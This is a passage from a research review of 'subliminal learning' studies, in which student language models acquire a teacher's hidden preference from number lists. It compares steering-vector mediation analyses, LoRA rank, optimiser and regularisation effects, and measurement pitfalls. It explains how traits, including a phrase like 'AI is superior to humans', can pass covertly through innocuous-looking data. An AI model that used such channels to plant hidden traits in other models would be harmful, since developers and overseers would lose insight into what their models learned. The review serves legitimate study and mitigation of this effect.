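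The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they perform many tasks with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

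Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If the map from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the names task, and reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for it. The proof only shows that a perfect map exists, and that map may amount to extreme overfitting. The experiments are more worrying because they scored the maps on examples held out of training.

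Restricting the map to linear directions avoids this result. With linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks represent some concepts non-linearly. Linearity is therefore a reasonable but unproven assumption for a trait such as liking cats.

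It also doesn't single out one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that clearly different vectors produced equivalent behaviour. A small calculation shows why this matters for a mediated share. Suppose training shifts a student's activation by $\Delta$, and the later layers respond in proportion to its component along $u$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 then accounts for the share

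$$\frac{(v\cdot\Delta)(v\cdot u)}{\Delta\cdot u}.$$

The share is 100% if $v$ points along either $\Delta$ or $u$, even when those two directions are 60 degrees apart. At that angle, the direction halfway between them gives 150%. If $\Delta$ and $u$ are perpendicular, the shift has no effect on the answer, but patching along the direction halfway between them still changes it, which is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. A search for the direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to exaggerate the mediated share.

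Moving an activation between students also assumes that the direction has the same role in both. This is partly testable. If the assumption holds, swapping the activation between two control students with different seeds should barely change how often they name the cat, and swapping it between two cat-trained students should preserve the preference.

Variables in the training data can also overlap. Number frequencies and divergence tokens might each appear to account for most of an effect, because some tokens contribute to both. Changing one while holding the other fixed would show how far the two can be separated.

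Researchers must assume that they have picked the right variable, both for a forward pass and for training. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that papers use words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" for different causal quantities, so a study should at least state which variable it changed and how. Researchers can also choose a direction using one set of students and questions, measure the share on another, and repeat the search in a network with random weights. If the search finds an equally good mediator in the random network, finding one in the trained student is not evidence that the student uses that direction.

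## Mediation studies of trait transfer

Several groups have looked for the mediator of a real transferred preference, somewhere between the teacher's prompt and the student's answer. In the most complete attempt, a June 2026 study, Blank and colleagues argue that one direction in the residual stream carries most of the preference, both in the teacher while it writes its lists and in the student after training.

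### Two vectors and four interventions

Blank and colleagues used the standard cat experiment, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Let $h_{\text{base}}(s,x)$ be the base model's activation for a request $x$ under system prompt $s$, and let $h_{\text{student}}(s,x)$ be the fine-tuned student's. The two vectors are average differences over many requests for numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
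v_{\text{teacher}}&=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{cat}},x)-h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right],\\
v_{\text{student}}&=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The teacher vector is the average effect of the cat prompt, and the student vector is the average effect of fine-tuning. Neither calculation uses questions about animals.

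The student's shift became increasingly aligned with the teacher vector during training. In a student trained on neutral lists, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Some similarity could come from wording shared by all the teachers' prompts, such as the instruction to let a preference show. But after the researchers subtracted the average vector over all traits, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and had almost no similarity to the other teachers' vectors.

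Two similar directions could still be irrelevant to the student's answers, so Blank and colleagues ran four interventions:

| Model changed | Intervention | Result | Closest mediation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Keep the cat prompt but remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the teacher writes | Students acquire almost none of the preference | Total indirect effect |
| Teacher | Drop the cat prompt and add $v_{\text{teacher}}$ | Students name cats well above the base rate | Natural indirect effect |
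| Student | Reset the student's activation along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model's value | Over half of the trait disappears | Total indirect effect |
| Student | Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model | The base model names cats much more often | Natural indirect effect |

The total indirect effect, $Y(1,M_1)-Y(1,M_0)$, is the drop in the outcome when the mediator is set to its untreated value while the treatment stays in place. The rest of the total effect in the student is the natural direct effect, which combines all other routes. Since the replacement removed over half of the trait, these other routes account for somewhat less than half.

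### How close the estimates come

The two tests that add a vector don't measure the natural indirect effect exactly, because the amounts added didn't match what the prompt or the training produced. To steer the Qwen teacher, Blank and colleagues added the vector from layer 23 at three times its measured size. For the Qwen student, they added the vector from layer 10 to every layer at 0.6 times its size.

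The removal tests come closer to the textbook quantity but differ from it in some ways. In the teacher, removal sets the activation along the vector to zero instead of to its value under a neutral prompt. In the student, the replacement value comes from the untrained base model instead of a control student, so the "treatment" includes any effect of fine-tuning on number lists, regardless of which model wrote them. The replacement in Qwen also acted on every layer, so later layers could not restore the component, and the mediator is one direction throughout the network. Replacing it in a single layer might remove less.

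A useful control would be to remove the otter vector from a cat-loving teacher. The vectors for different animals overlap, so removing the cat vector also removes part of the effect of any "you love" prompt. If removing the otter vector blocked the cat preference just as well, the result would depend on that shared part, not on anything specific to cats.

Blank and colleagues repeated the tests with a teacher that had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. Its students named cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data. Adding the student vector to the base model reproduced 58% of the preference, while subtracting it from the student removed over 80%. The invented example had a similar gap because the activation mattered more in the trained student. In Blank and colleagues' study, the two tests also used different strengths and layers, so the gap can't be attributed to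 an interaction alone.

They also measured how much of the prompt's effect on the numbers the vector reproduces. With no system prompt, the base model's average loss on the cat teacher's lists was 0.727 per token, and the cat prompt lowered it by 0.141. Adding the teacher vector at half strength in every layer, at the marker that opens the model's turn, lowered the loss by 0.045, about a third as much. The prompt evidently changes a teacher's number choices in many ways that this one vector doesn't reproduce, even though removing the vector blocks nearly all of the transfer.

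### Predicting which traits transfer

If the vector carries the preference, a preference should transfer only when its vector can change the model's answers. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. They added each animal's teacher vector to Qwen, recorded how often Qwen named the animal, and compared that rate with the rate in students trained on number lists. The two rates had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made Qwen name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

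With 16 animals, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The correlation also doesn't estimate any of the mediation effects, because it compares animals instead of changing the vector for one animal. It may arise because Qwen names some animals readily, whatever method is used to promote them. The peacock also fits the pattern only with longer training. Its vector worked well, but students didn't acquire the preference in the usual two passes. They did after ten, at about the rate predicted from the vector. A fair comparison would need ten passes for the other 15 animals as well, and Blank and colleagues mention that their Qwen results were less clear after longer training.

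Their experiments with steered teachers are better evidence. The researchers replaced the system prompt with a vector they chose, such as one for pirate speech, one for a Shakespearean style, or a random one. By several internal measures, the students learned every vector, including the random ones. But their answers changed noticeably only for vectors that can also change answers when added directly. So a student can acquire the mediator without showing any trait, as the steering-vector account predicts for vectors with no meaning.

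The same account should explain why transfer between different models is so weak. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and OLMo-3-7B, each with its own vectors for ten traits, and measured how much this helped a model predict lists written by itself or by the other model:

$$\text{relative improvement}=\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}}-L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. Steering helped most reliably on a model's own lists, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's lists harder to predict. This is a test of the link from vector to numbers, with no student involved. But training gave a consistent result. A Qwen student trained on OLMo's cat lists named the cat in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% for untrained Qwen. Between two versions of OLMo with much of their training in common, the vectors did help with each other's lists.

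Blank and colleagues present the vector as a partial explanation. In Qwen, adding it produced a weaker preference for cats than the fine-tuned student had, and removing it left some of the student's preference. The effect was much weaker in Gemma. Nearly all the ordinary teachers in the study got their preference from a prompt.

### Students of prompted teachers and steered teachers

In August 2026 Hadley and Gultepe reported that prompted teachers and steered teachers produce different kinds of student. They worked with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their vector for an animal $a$ came from asking the model to talk about it:

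$$v_a=h(\text{"Tell me about } a\text{"})-\frac{1}{55}\sum_{a'}h(\text{"Tell me about } a'\text{"}),$$

where the sum covers 55 animals. They steered some teachers by adding this vector at one layer and gave others a prompt about loving the animal. Then they measured the average shift that LoRA caused in each student's activations while the student processed neutral number lists.

When Hadley and Gultepe steered a teacher towards cats, its student's similarity to $v_{\text{cat}}$ peaked sharply at the layer where they had steered the teacher. The prompted teacher's student showed only a slight similarity, in the last few layers, although its preference for cats was at least as strong. Hadley and Gultepe also identified the words that the shifts would make more probable. These were words like "Cats" and "CAT" for students of steered teachers, but mostly unrelated words and fragments for students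 of prompted teachers.

It would be easy to take this as a refutation of the steering-vector account, but the two groups compared students with different vectors:

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A request for numbers | A request to talk about an animal |
| Comparison | "You love cats" against a neutral prompt | Cats against the average of 55 animals |
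| What the vector represents | Whatever the cat prompt changes while the model prepares to write numbers | What distinguishes cats as a topic |

Experimenters steer a teacher by adding exactly $v_{\text{cat}}$, but the prompt "You love cats" may change how a teacher processes a request for numbers in a quite different way. A student could copy the prompt's effect perfectly and still show little similarity to $v_{\text{cat}}$. The papers measured different mediators, so both can be right on this point.

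Hadley and Gultepe anticipated this objection and ran a test that doesn't depend on $v_{\text{cat}}$. They froze the model and trained a single vector at one layer to predict a teacher's lists. The vector reliably changed the model's preference only when the lists came from a steered teacher, and in that case it worked better than LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt likewise recovered steering vectors accurately from steered teachers' lists, but their preliminary attempts with prompted teachers failed, even though their method could spread the vector over a range of layers.

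This result is harder to reconcile with Blank's account. If a prompted teacher behaves much like a steered one, a single vector ought to capture enough of the prompt's effect. However, Blank and colleagues calculated their vectors from activations, with access to the teacher's prompt or to a finished student, while Hadley and Gultepe tried to learn one from the lists alone. A vector that produces the preference may exist even if training on the lists doesn't find it. In Blank's measurement, the teacher vector accounted for only a third of the prompt's effect on number probabilities. A single vector trained to predict the numbers also has to approximate the other two thirds, so the vector that fits best may not produce the preference for cats. LoRA has many more parameters and can fit the rest separately.

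How much of the preference passes through Blank's vector in Hadley and Gultepe's models remains in dispute. Their Llama students are well suited to a test because they named the target animal almost every time after training on a prompted teacher's lists. An experimenter could reset such a student's activation along Blank's vector, then along $v_{\text{cat}}$, then along both. If only the reset along Blank's vector removed the preference, the choice of vector would explain the conflict. If neither did, the steering-vector account would be hard to defend for these models.

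Evidence from steered teachers is already strong. When Morgulis and Hewitt moved the range of layers where they steered the teacher, the layer with the greatest similarity in the student moved with it. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed. Steered teachers are therefore convenient for experiments, but prompted teachers may not work the same way.

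### Why the learned direction can differ from the teacher's

Even when the teacher is steered, a student can learn a direction that differs from the teacher's. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation. In the paper's setup, the teacher has a known vector $\Delta_T$, and the student trains only a single vector, starting from zero, with all the model's weights frozen.

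Some directions in the residual stream strongly affect which numbers the model writes, while others hardly matter. The Fisher matrix $F$ records this sensitivity. Chen and colleagues show that the first training step points approximately towards

$$F\Delta_T=\sum_i\lambda_i\delta_i u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions, $\delta_i$ is the teacher vector's component along $u_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity of the number choices to that direction. The step exaggerates the parts of the teacher's vector that matter most for numbers. More data would estimate this direction more precisely without bringing it any closer to $\Delta_T$.

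Further training gradually corrects the distortion. With learning rate $\eta$, and leaving noise aside, the student's component along $u_i$ after $k$ steps is

$$\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^k\right]\delta_i.$$

Suppose the teacher's vector has two equal components, and $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. After one step, the student has acquired 10% of the first component and 1% of the second, and its cosine similarity to the teacher is 0.77. After 100 steps, it has acquired nearly all of the first and 63% of the second, and the similarity is 0.98.

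In practice the student trains only on the numbers the teacher sampled, not on the teacher's full probabilities. This adds noise, and the process that restores the weak components also amplifies their noise. With $N$ training tokens, the noise variance along $u_i$ grows towards $1/(N\lambda_i)$, so a direction with a tenth of the sensitivity ends up with ten times the variance. Past some point, more training on the same lists makes the student's vector worse.

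Experiments on Qwen supported this. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. When it learned from sampled numbers, 500 lists gave the best vector after 100 steps, and the error rose after that. Each time Chen and colleagues doubled the number of lists, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. Sampling new replies to the same 500 requests helped as much as adding new requests, which also suggests that the problem was noise rather than a lack of variety.

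A moderate similarity between teacher and student vectors is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the similarity depends on how long the student trained and how many number lists it saw. It should also depend on the carrier, since the directions that matter for numbers may differ from those that matter for code.

The account might also explain why nobody has recovered a working vector from a prompted teacher's lists. If the relevant direction has little effect on number choices, sampling noise could hide it. Chen and colleagues studied only steered teachers and single-vector students, so this is a guess. Training a single vector on a prompted teacher's full probabilities would test this guess. If the vector produced the preference, sampling noise was the obstacle. If it still failed, one vector is probably too crude an approximation of the prompt.

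### Narrowing the carrier

Other studies intervened on the material that passes from teacher to student. Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens during fine-tuning, which eliminated the effect, according to Nief and colleagues. Morgulis and Hewitt describe why such tokens might matter. The preceding text largely determines what comes next at most positions, but at a few, several continuations are about equally plausible and the teacher's bias can decide between them.

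Masking divergence tokens is closer to deleting a mediator than to setting it to its neutral value, a difference that mattered a great deal for Gemini's date responses. To measure the natural effect, an experimenter would replace each divergence token with the token a neutral teacher would have chosen.

The result also follows largely from the definition of a divergence position when every teacher always picks its most probable token. After the same preceding text, all the teachers would then write the same token at every other position. Those tokens can't teach the student to favour one teacher's choices over another's, so masking the divergence positions removes nearly all the information about the trait. When teachers sample at random, the other positions do carry small differences in token frequency, and how much those add is an empirical question. In both cases, masking shows where the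 lists differ but not how the difference produces a preference for cats.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, narrowed the carrier in a different way. Their Qwen student didn't learn to predict the teacher's numbers. Instead it learned to match the activations of a cat-loving teacher in the last layer, at only $k$ randomly chosen coordinates out of 3,584:

| Coordinates matched | Student names the cat |
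|---|---|
| 1 | About 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 50–63% |
| 500 | About 88% |

Models without the bias named the cat about 3% of the time, and the teacher did so in 90.1% of answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is low-dimensional, but this doesn't follow. The student matched those few coordinates at every token of 3,000 number lists, and each coordinate depends on almost all of the network's weights. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $k$ coordinates at token $x$ with respect to the weights. Early in training, the combinations of weights that the student can learn about are those covered by

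$$\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x.$$

Each term has rank at most $k$, but the sum over $N$ tokens can have rank up to $kN$, so two coordinates can supply thousands of separate constraints. The experiment is good evidence that a very narrow channel can carry the preference. It doesn't show how many directions the student uses afterwards, because the researchers restricted only what the student copied, not what happened inside it.

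### Switching the adapter on at chosen tokens

An experimenter can also switch LoRA's addition to the weights on at some tokens and off at others within a single run of the model. Nief and colleagues did this with Qwen students that had trained under the default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", followed by a sentence about being helpful. The results for cats and eagles had this pattern:

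| | LoRA off at all other tokens | LoRA on at all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA off at "Qwen" | Untrained model | Very little of the preference |
| LoRA on at "Qwen" | Most of the preference | Trained student |

These four conditions form a crossover design in which the mediator is the computation at the word "Qwen". The natural indirect effect is measured by switching LoRA on at that word in an otherwise untrained model. Switching it off at that word in the trained student gives the total indirect effect. Both are large, and the direct effect through all other tokens is small. Nief and colleagues further narrowed the location to the MLP layers in the first half of the network.

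The mixed conditions are unnatural because the student never trained with LoRA active at only some tokens. Nief and colleagues also point out that parts of a network can interfere with one another, so a smaller set of the other tokens might produce the preference even though all of them together have a weak effect.

Nief and colleagues' next experiment shows that the signal doesn't have to start at "Qwen". They copied outputs from the student's early MLP layers into an untrained model with a ChatGPT system prompt. The preference appeared when they inserted these outputs at many different tokens, but not at the last token before the answer. Later layers apparently have to collect the signal from earlier tokens through attention. When they trained students with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that every chat contains. The word "Qwen" seems to matter because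 it was in every training example and test question, rather than because of any link to cats.

These findings fit reasonably well with a steering vector. For many of their tests, Blank and colleagues measured a vector at the start of the model's turn but changed activations at every token of the prompt, including the tokens that Nief's group identified. Nief and colleagues also found that, below rank 64, the largest single component of each LoRA matrix was enough to produce most of the effect. Such a component always moves a layer's output along one line, but the distance depends on the input. So a student could rely on one direction and still show the trait only in a familiar context, which a constant vector can't do. Resetting Blank's vector at the "Qwen" tokens alone would show whether the two groups have found the same mediator.

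### Splitting the reward and blocking a path

In Kim and Choi's experiments the carrier is a score, so they could remove the trait from it directly. Each list that a student wrote got a score from its own judge and another from the judge of its twin run, which preferred a different animal. With $c$ for the average of the two scores and $s$ for half their difference, the student trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s.$$

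At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary reward. At $\alpha=0$ both twins get the same reward, with no trace of which animal their judge prefers.

Kim and Choi tried this on sloths and lemurs in two settings, with eight pairs of Llama students in each. Removing the difference lowered the measure of transfer, $S$, by 0.107 with fine-tuned judges and invented words ($p=0.023$) and by 0.084 with prompted judges and numbers ($p=0.031$). Ordinary transfer over all 16 pairs in those settings had averaged 0.082 and 0.060, so the intervention removed essentially all of it. The students changed as much overall and followed the list rules as well as before, so the loss of transfer didn't come from weaker training.

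With $\alpha=0$, the twins no longer differ systematically, so the expected transfer is zero whatever the mechanism. The test confirms that nothing else leaked between the two conditions, but it can't show which feature of the scores matters. Kim and Choi's other changes to the reward are more informative about that. Replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks did not detectably change transfer in either setting, so the order of the lists is enough to produce transfer. In the setting with numbers, transfer also survived when they averaged each score over the list's tokens, which removes the effect of length, and when they subtracted the base model's own score.

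They then looked for the route inside the student, using the gradient to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the student's preference and the probability of each list. Between 76% and 85% of this gradient passed through the activation at the first token of the text. Many attention heads attend to that token by default, and much of the path ran through a single neuron in the early layers. This route looked like an excellent candidate for the mediator.

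But transfer still occurred when Kim and Choi blocked the path during training and when they froze the neuron's output weights, so they concluded that location does not establish cause.

The optimiser explains most of the discrepancy. The map described the step that plain gradient descent would take, but the students were trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 30 and a hundred others have gradients of 1. The large one makes up 90% (900/1,000) of the gradient's squared length. If AdamW moves every weight by about the same amount, that weight makes up only about 1% (1/101) of the update's squared length. In the real students, the path through the first token carried between 0.6% and 13% of the update.

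When one path is blocked, a student can learn to use another, so the surviving transfer by itself shows only that the blocked path is unnecessary. The weights in that path made up a small share of the actual update, which suggests that ordinary students made little use of it. Resetting only those weights to their original values in a trained student would measure their contribution more directly.

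The gradient also changes as the student learns. Near the end of training, the alignment between the judges' scores and the student's gradient had the same sign as the final transfer in 51 of 102 pairs of students, no better than chance. When Kim and Choi recalculated the gradient at saved checkpoints and combined it with the weight changes AdamW had made, the result gave the right direction for the change in $S$ in 59 of 60 intervals.

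## How results depend on training settings, random seeds and measures

Most of the mediation studies trained their students with LoRA at a low rank, an optimiser from the Adam family and about 10,000 number lists. Changing one of these settings can make the preference disappear, leaving no effect for a mediator to explain. In June 2026 Nief and colleagues concluded from such failures that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Five months later Feng and colleagues got strong transfer without LoRA.

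### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at ranks from 1 to 512 and also varied the system prompt. These are the percentages of answers that named the wolf, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model:

| Prompt in training | Prompt at test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
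| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When the two prompts match, transfer rises with rank and then falls. The rank at which transfer peaks depends on the animal, and for cats it was 8. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced no transfer.

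But Nief and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0002, at every rank, and this puts low ranks at a disadvantage. They set $\alpha=r$, so LoRA adds

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} b_k\,(a_k\cdot x)$$

to a layer's output for an input $x$, where $b_k$ is a column of $B$ and $a_k$ a row of $A$. $B$ starts at zero, and Adam's first step moves each of its entries by about the learning rate, whatever the rank. For a single training example, all $r$ terms push the output the same way. Rank 64 therefore moves it about 32 times as far as rank 2.

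Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer at the shared learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks, and transfer fell as rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%.

More data closed the gap, and with 500,000 examples the preference for cats passed strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. The additional lists had to be new, since high-rank students trained for 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples still acquired a weaker preference than those trained for two passes over 25,800.

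Feng and colleagues reported results for each rank at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, often with only one seed. They also tried choosing the learning rate by how well the student predicted held-out lists from the teacher. With that method, transfer still declined as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. A developer who tunes only for the task might therefore never see the owl and dog preferences.

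I don't think Nief's results show that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, because LoRA is not necessary for it. Morgulis and Hewitt also found transfer under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 lists, although their teachers were steered rather than prompted. But with a prompted teacher and the usual 10,000 lists, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can determine whether researchers see the effect.

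### The system prompt

Every test prompt needs its own untrained baseline, but Nief and colleagues give only one untrained rate per animal. For the wolf that rate is 8.9%, so the 19.9% measured with mismatched prompts seems to show weak transfer. However, students tested with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf in 15.5–19.9% of answers whether they had trained with Qwen's prompt or an empty one, and rank made little difference. The untrained model probably names the wolf about as often with that prompt, and if so, the mismatch removed the preference entirely.

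The prompt used in training also matters, but its effect varies by animal. Replacing Qwen's prompt with ChatGPT's in both training and testing raised the wolf rate at rank 8 from 20.8% to 97.9%, but cut the cat rate from 39.0% to 0.6%. Nief and colleagues suggest that transfer usually requires a named entity, such as "Qwen", that the model can associate the trait with. Consistent with this, nonsense text in the system prompt produced almost no transfer for wolves. For eagles at rank 8, however, it produced a higher rate than Qwen's prompt (39.6% compared with 22.8%).

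### Two kinds of regularisation

Feng and colleagues found that regularisation, which restricts how freely a model can fit its training data, can make a student more likely to pick up a new favourite animal. Without regularisation, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists almost never named the cat as its favourite. When they shrank LoRA's weights slightly after every training step, the rate rose to about 80%.

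Feng and colleagues suggest that a favourite animal is a simple change to the model, which a restricted student learns instead of memorising lists. The weights give this some support, since with one of the penalties, a single direction per weight matrix held 87% of the squared size of the student's update. They also count extra data as a form of regularisation, but its effect may have another explanation, because more lists average out the sampling noise that Chen and colleagues described.

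Two months before Feng's study, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that a penalty reduces transfer. Their penalty discourages the student from departing from the base model's token probabilities. It applies at full strength during the first of three passes through the data, then fades to zero. Averaged over five models and twelve animals, training on number lists raised an animal's probability by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. They also trained students on a biased teacher's solutions to school maths problems. There the penalty reduced the increase from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the students' gains in maths were nearly the same, at 23.0 points without it and 22.2 with it.

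The two penalties act on different things. A weight penalty leaves the training target alone, so the student still has to predict the teacher's numbers, only by simpler means. Yanagisawa's penalty changes the target. Suppose that at some position the teacher's probabilities are $p$ and the base model's are $p_0$. Then the student's probabilities $q$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i+\lambda\sum_i p_{0,i}\log\frac{p_{0,i}}{q_i}$$

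are

$$q=\frac{p+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

Yanagisawa and colleagues used $\lambda=1$, which trains the student toward the midpoint between the teacher and the base model, although the exact mixture differs because they soften the probabilities first. The trait can pass only through the difference between $p$ and $p_0$, and the penalty halves that difference. This would explain why the preference grows more slowly at first, but not why it stays low after the penalty has faded.

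Feng and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another, on answer pairs selected to favour owls. Strengthening DPO's own penalty for drift from the starting model increased transfer, so a penalty on outputs doesn't always protect a student. The comparison is difficult, though, because DPO's penalty setting also determines how far apart the student must push the two answers' probabilities before the training pressure fades.

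Yanagisawa and colleagues report no measure of task learning for number lists, so their penalised students may simply have learned less from the teacher. A fairer test would apply both penalties to the same lists, model and rank, and compare students that predict the teacher's held-out numbers equally well.

### Is Adam necessary?

Unlike Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't adjust the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that SGD students fitted the number lists about as well as Adam students but didn't acquire the preference. They attribute this to a small group of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominate SGD's updates and mask the signal. When they froze the tenth of the weights to which Adam gave the smallest steps and trained the rest at one shared rate, the preference transferred. This suggests to me that the very large gradients prevent transfer,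 and that adapting the step sizes is only one way to solve the problem.

Nief and colleagues found about as much transfer with SGD and Muon, a newer optimiser, as with Adam. Blank and colleagues could not replicate the SGD result with Nief's settings. Morgulis and Hewitt achieved transfer with SGD from steered teachers after searching over settings.

The amount of data explains part of the conflict. Feng and colleagues gave SGD a learning rate of 3, 15,000 times their rate for Adam. After 4,500 steps, a student trained on 100,000 different lists had acquired the preference for cats, while a student trained on 10,000 lists repeated 30 times had not. With Adam, a student did acquire it from the repeated lists. So SGD can pass on the preference, but it seems to need more different lists than Adam does. This doesn't explain why Nief succeeded with SGD on 10,000 lists. The obvious next step is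 for the groups to exchange their lists.

### The conflict over Llama 3.1

Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B for cats, eagles or wolves at any rank. Blank and colleagues found that the same model did pick up traits, including a preference for tigers from paraphrased text. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 student models named the target animal almost every time. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw only a weak effect, but they used the older Llama 3.

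The choice of animals and the size of the training steps could each account for some of this. Blank's usual recipe multiplies LoRA's output by 4 and uses half of Nief's learning rate, so its first steps change the weights about twice as much. In Qwen, transfer at low ranks depends heavily on the learning rate, and Nief's single rate may be too low for Llama. Nobody has tested this, though a sweep of learning rates on Nief's three animals would take little compute. Until someone runs one, I wouldn't describe Llama 3.1 as resistant.

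### Why the dataset is the independent unit

Two datasets from the same teacher can differ a lot in how well they carry the preference. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the lists explained most of the variation between students, and the training seed explained much less. With $D$ datasets, $T$ training runs on each and $n$ answers per run, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{DT}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{DTn},$$

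where the three $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations between datasets, between training runs and between single answers.

Suppose $\sigma_D$ is 10 percentage points, $\sigma_T$ is 3 and $\sigma_A$ is 49. Ten students trained on the same dataset, with 5,000 answers each, give a standard error of 10 points. If each student is trained on a different dataset instead, the standard error falls to 3.3 points. Both designs need ten training runs, and collecting more answers would barely reduce the standard error in either.

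Even 10,000 lists may contain less independent information than their number suggests. Feng and colleagues point out that Blank and colleagues used shared random seeds to sample the lists they released. Feng's group repeated its test of many passes on freshly sampled lists and reached similar conclusions.

Kim and Choi's twin runs also remove variation from the movement that both twins share, whose standard deviation was 1.4 to 8.5 times the trait signal. If that signal is $S$, half the difference between the twins, then an unpaired comparison with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level would need about eight runs per animal at a ratio of 1.4 and about 280 at a ratio of 8.5.

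### Drift without a preference

Training on neutral data can also move a preference. Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked how likely students were to name each animal while training on a neutral teacher's output. The higher an animal's initial probability, the more it fluctuated, with a correlation of 0.87 for number lists and 0.83 for maths solutions. This is partly because the same small change in log-odds moves a probability of 20% about 160 times as far as a probability of 0.1%. The larger fluctuations still mean that tests of popular animals need more runs.

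The choice of neutral data can even reverse a result. These are the probabilities of "dog" in Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training data | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Lists from a neutral teacher | 20.4% |
| Lists from a dog-loving teacher | 6.4% |
| Random numbers | 4.2% |

The dog-loving teacher's student moved 14 points away from dogs compared with the neutral teacher's student, but 2 points towards them compared with the student trained on random numbers. The base model already assigns high probability to a neutral teacher's lists, so training on them changes it little. It assigns lower probability to a prompted teacher's lists and to random numbers. This is another reason to use a teacher that loves some other animal as the control.

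### How the measure changes the verdict

Log-odds and percentages can rank the same effects in opposite orders. In Yanagisawa's data, the probability of "panda" in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16.6% to 59.1%, a change of 2.0 in log-odds. The probability of "raven" in Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.01% to 0.39%, a change of about 3.7. The raven effect is much larger in log-odds, even though the student would name a raven only about once in 250 answers.

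Probabilities can also reveal a change that sampling misses. In one of Kim and Choi's comparisons, 15 of 16 pairs of students moved toward their judge's preference, but how often they chose the animal changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Morgulis and Hewitt measured the average probability per token for whole phrases such as "AI is superior to humans". If that average rises from 1% to 10% for a ten-token phrase, the phrase becomes ten billion times as likely but will still almost never appear in samples.

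Direct questions can also miss traits that students have picked up. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's animal in everyday answers. They recommend measuring both kinds of answer. In Nief's experiments, students of the wolf-preferring teacher often named the wolverine, which a search for "wolf" doesn't count.

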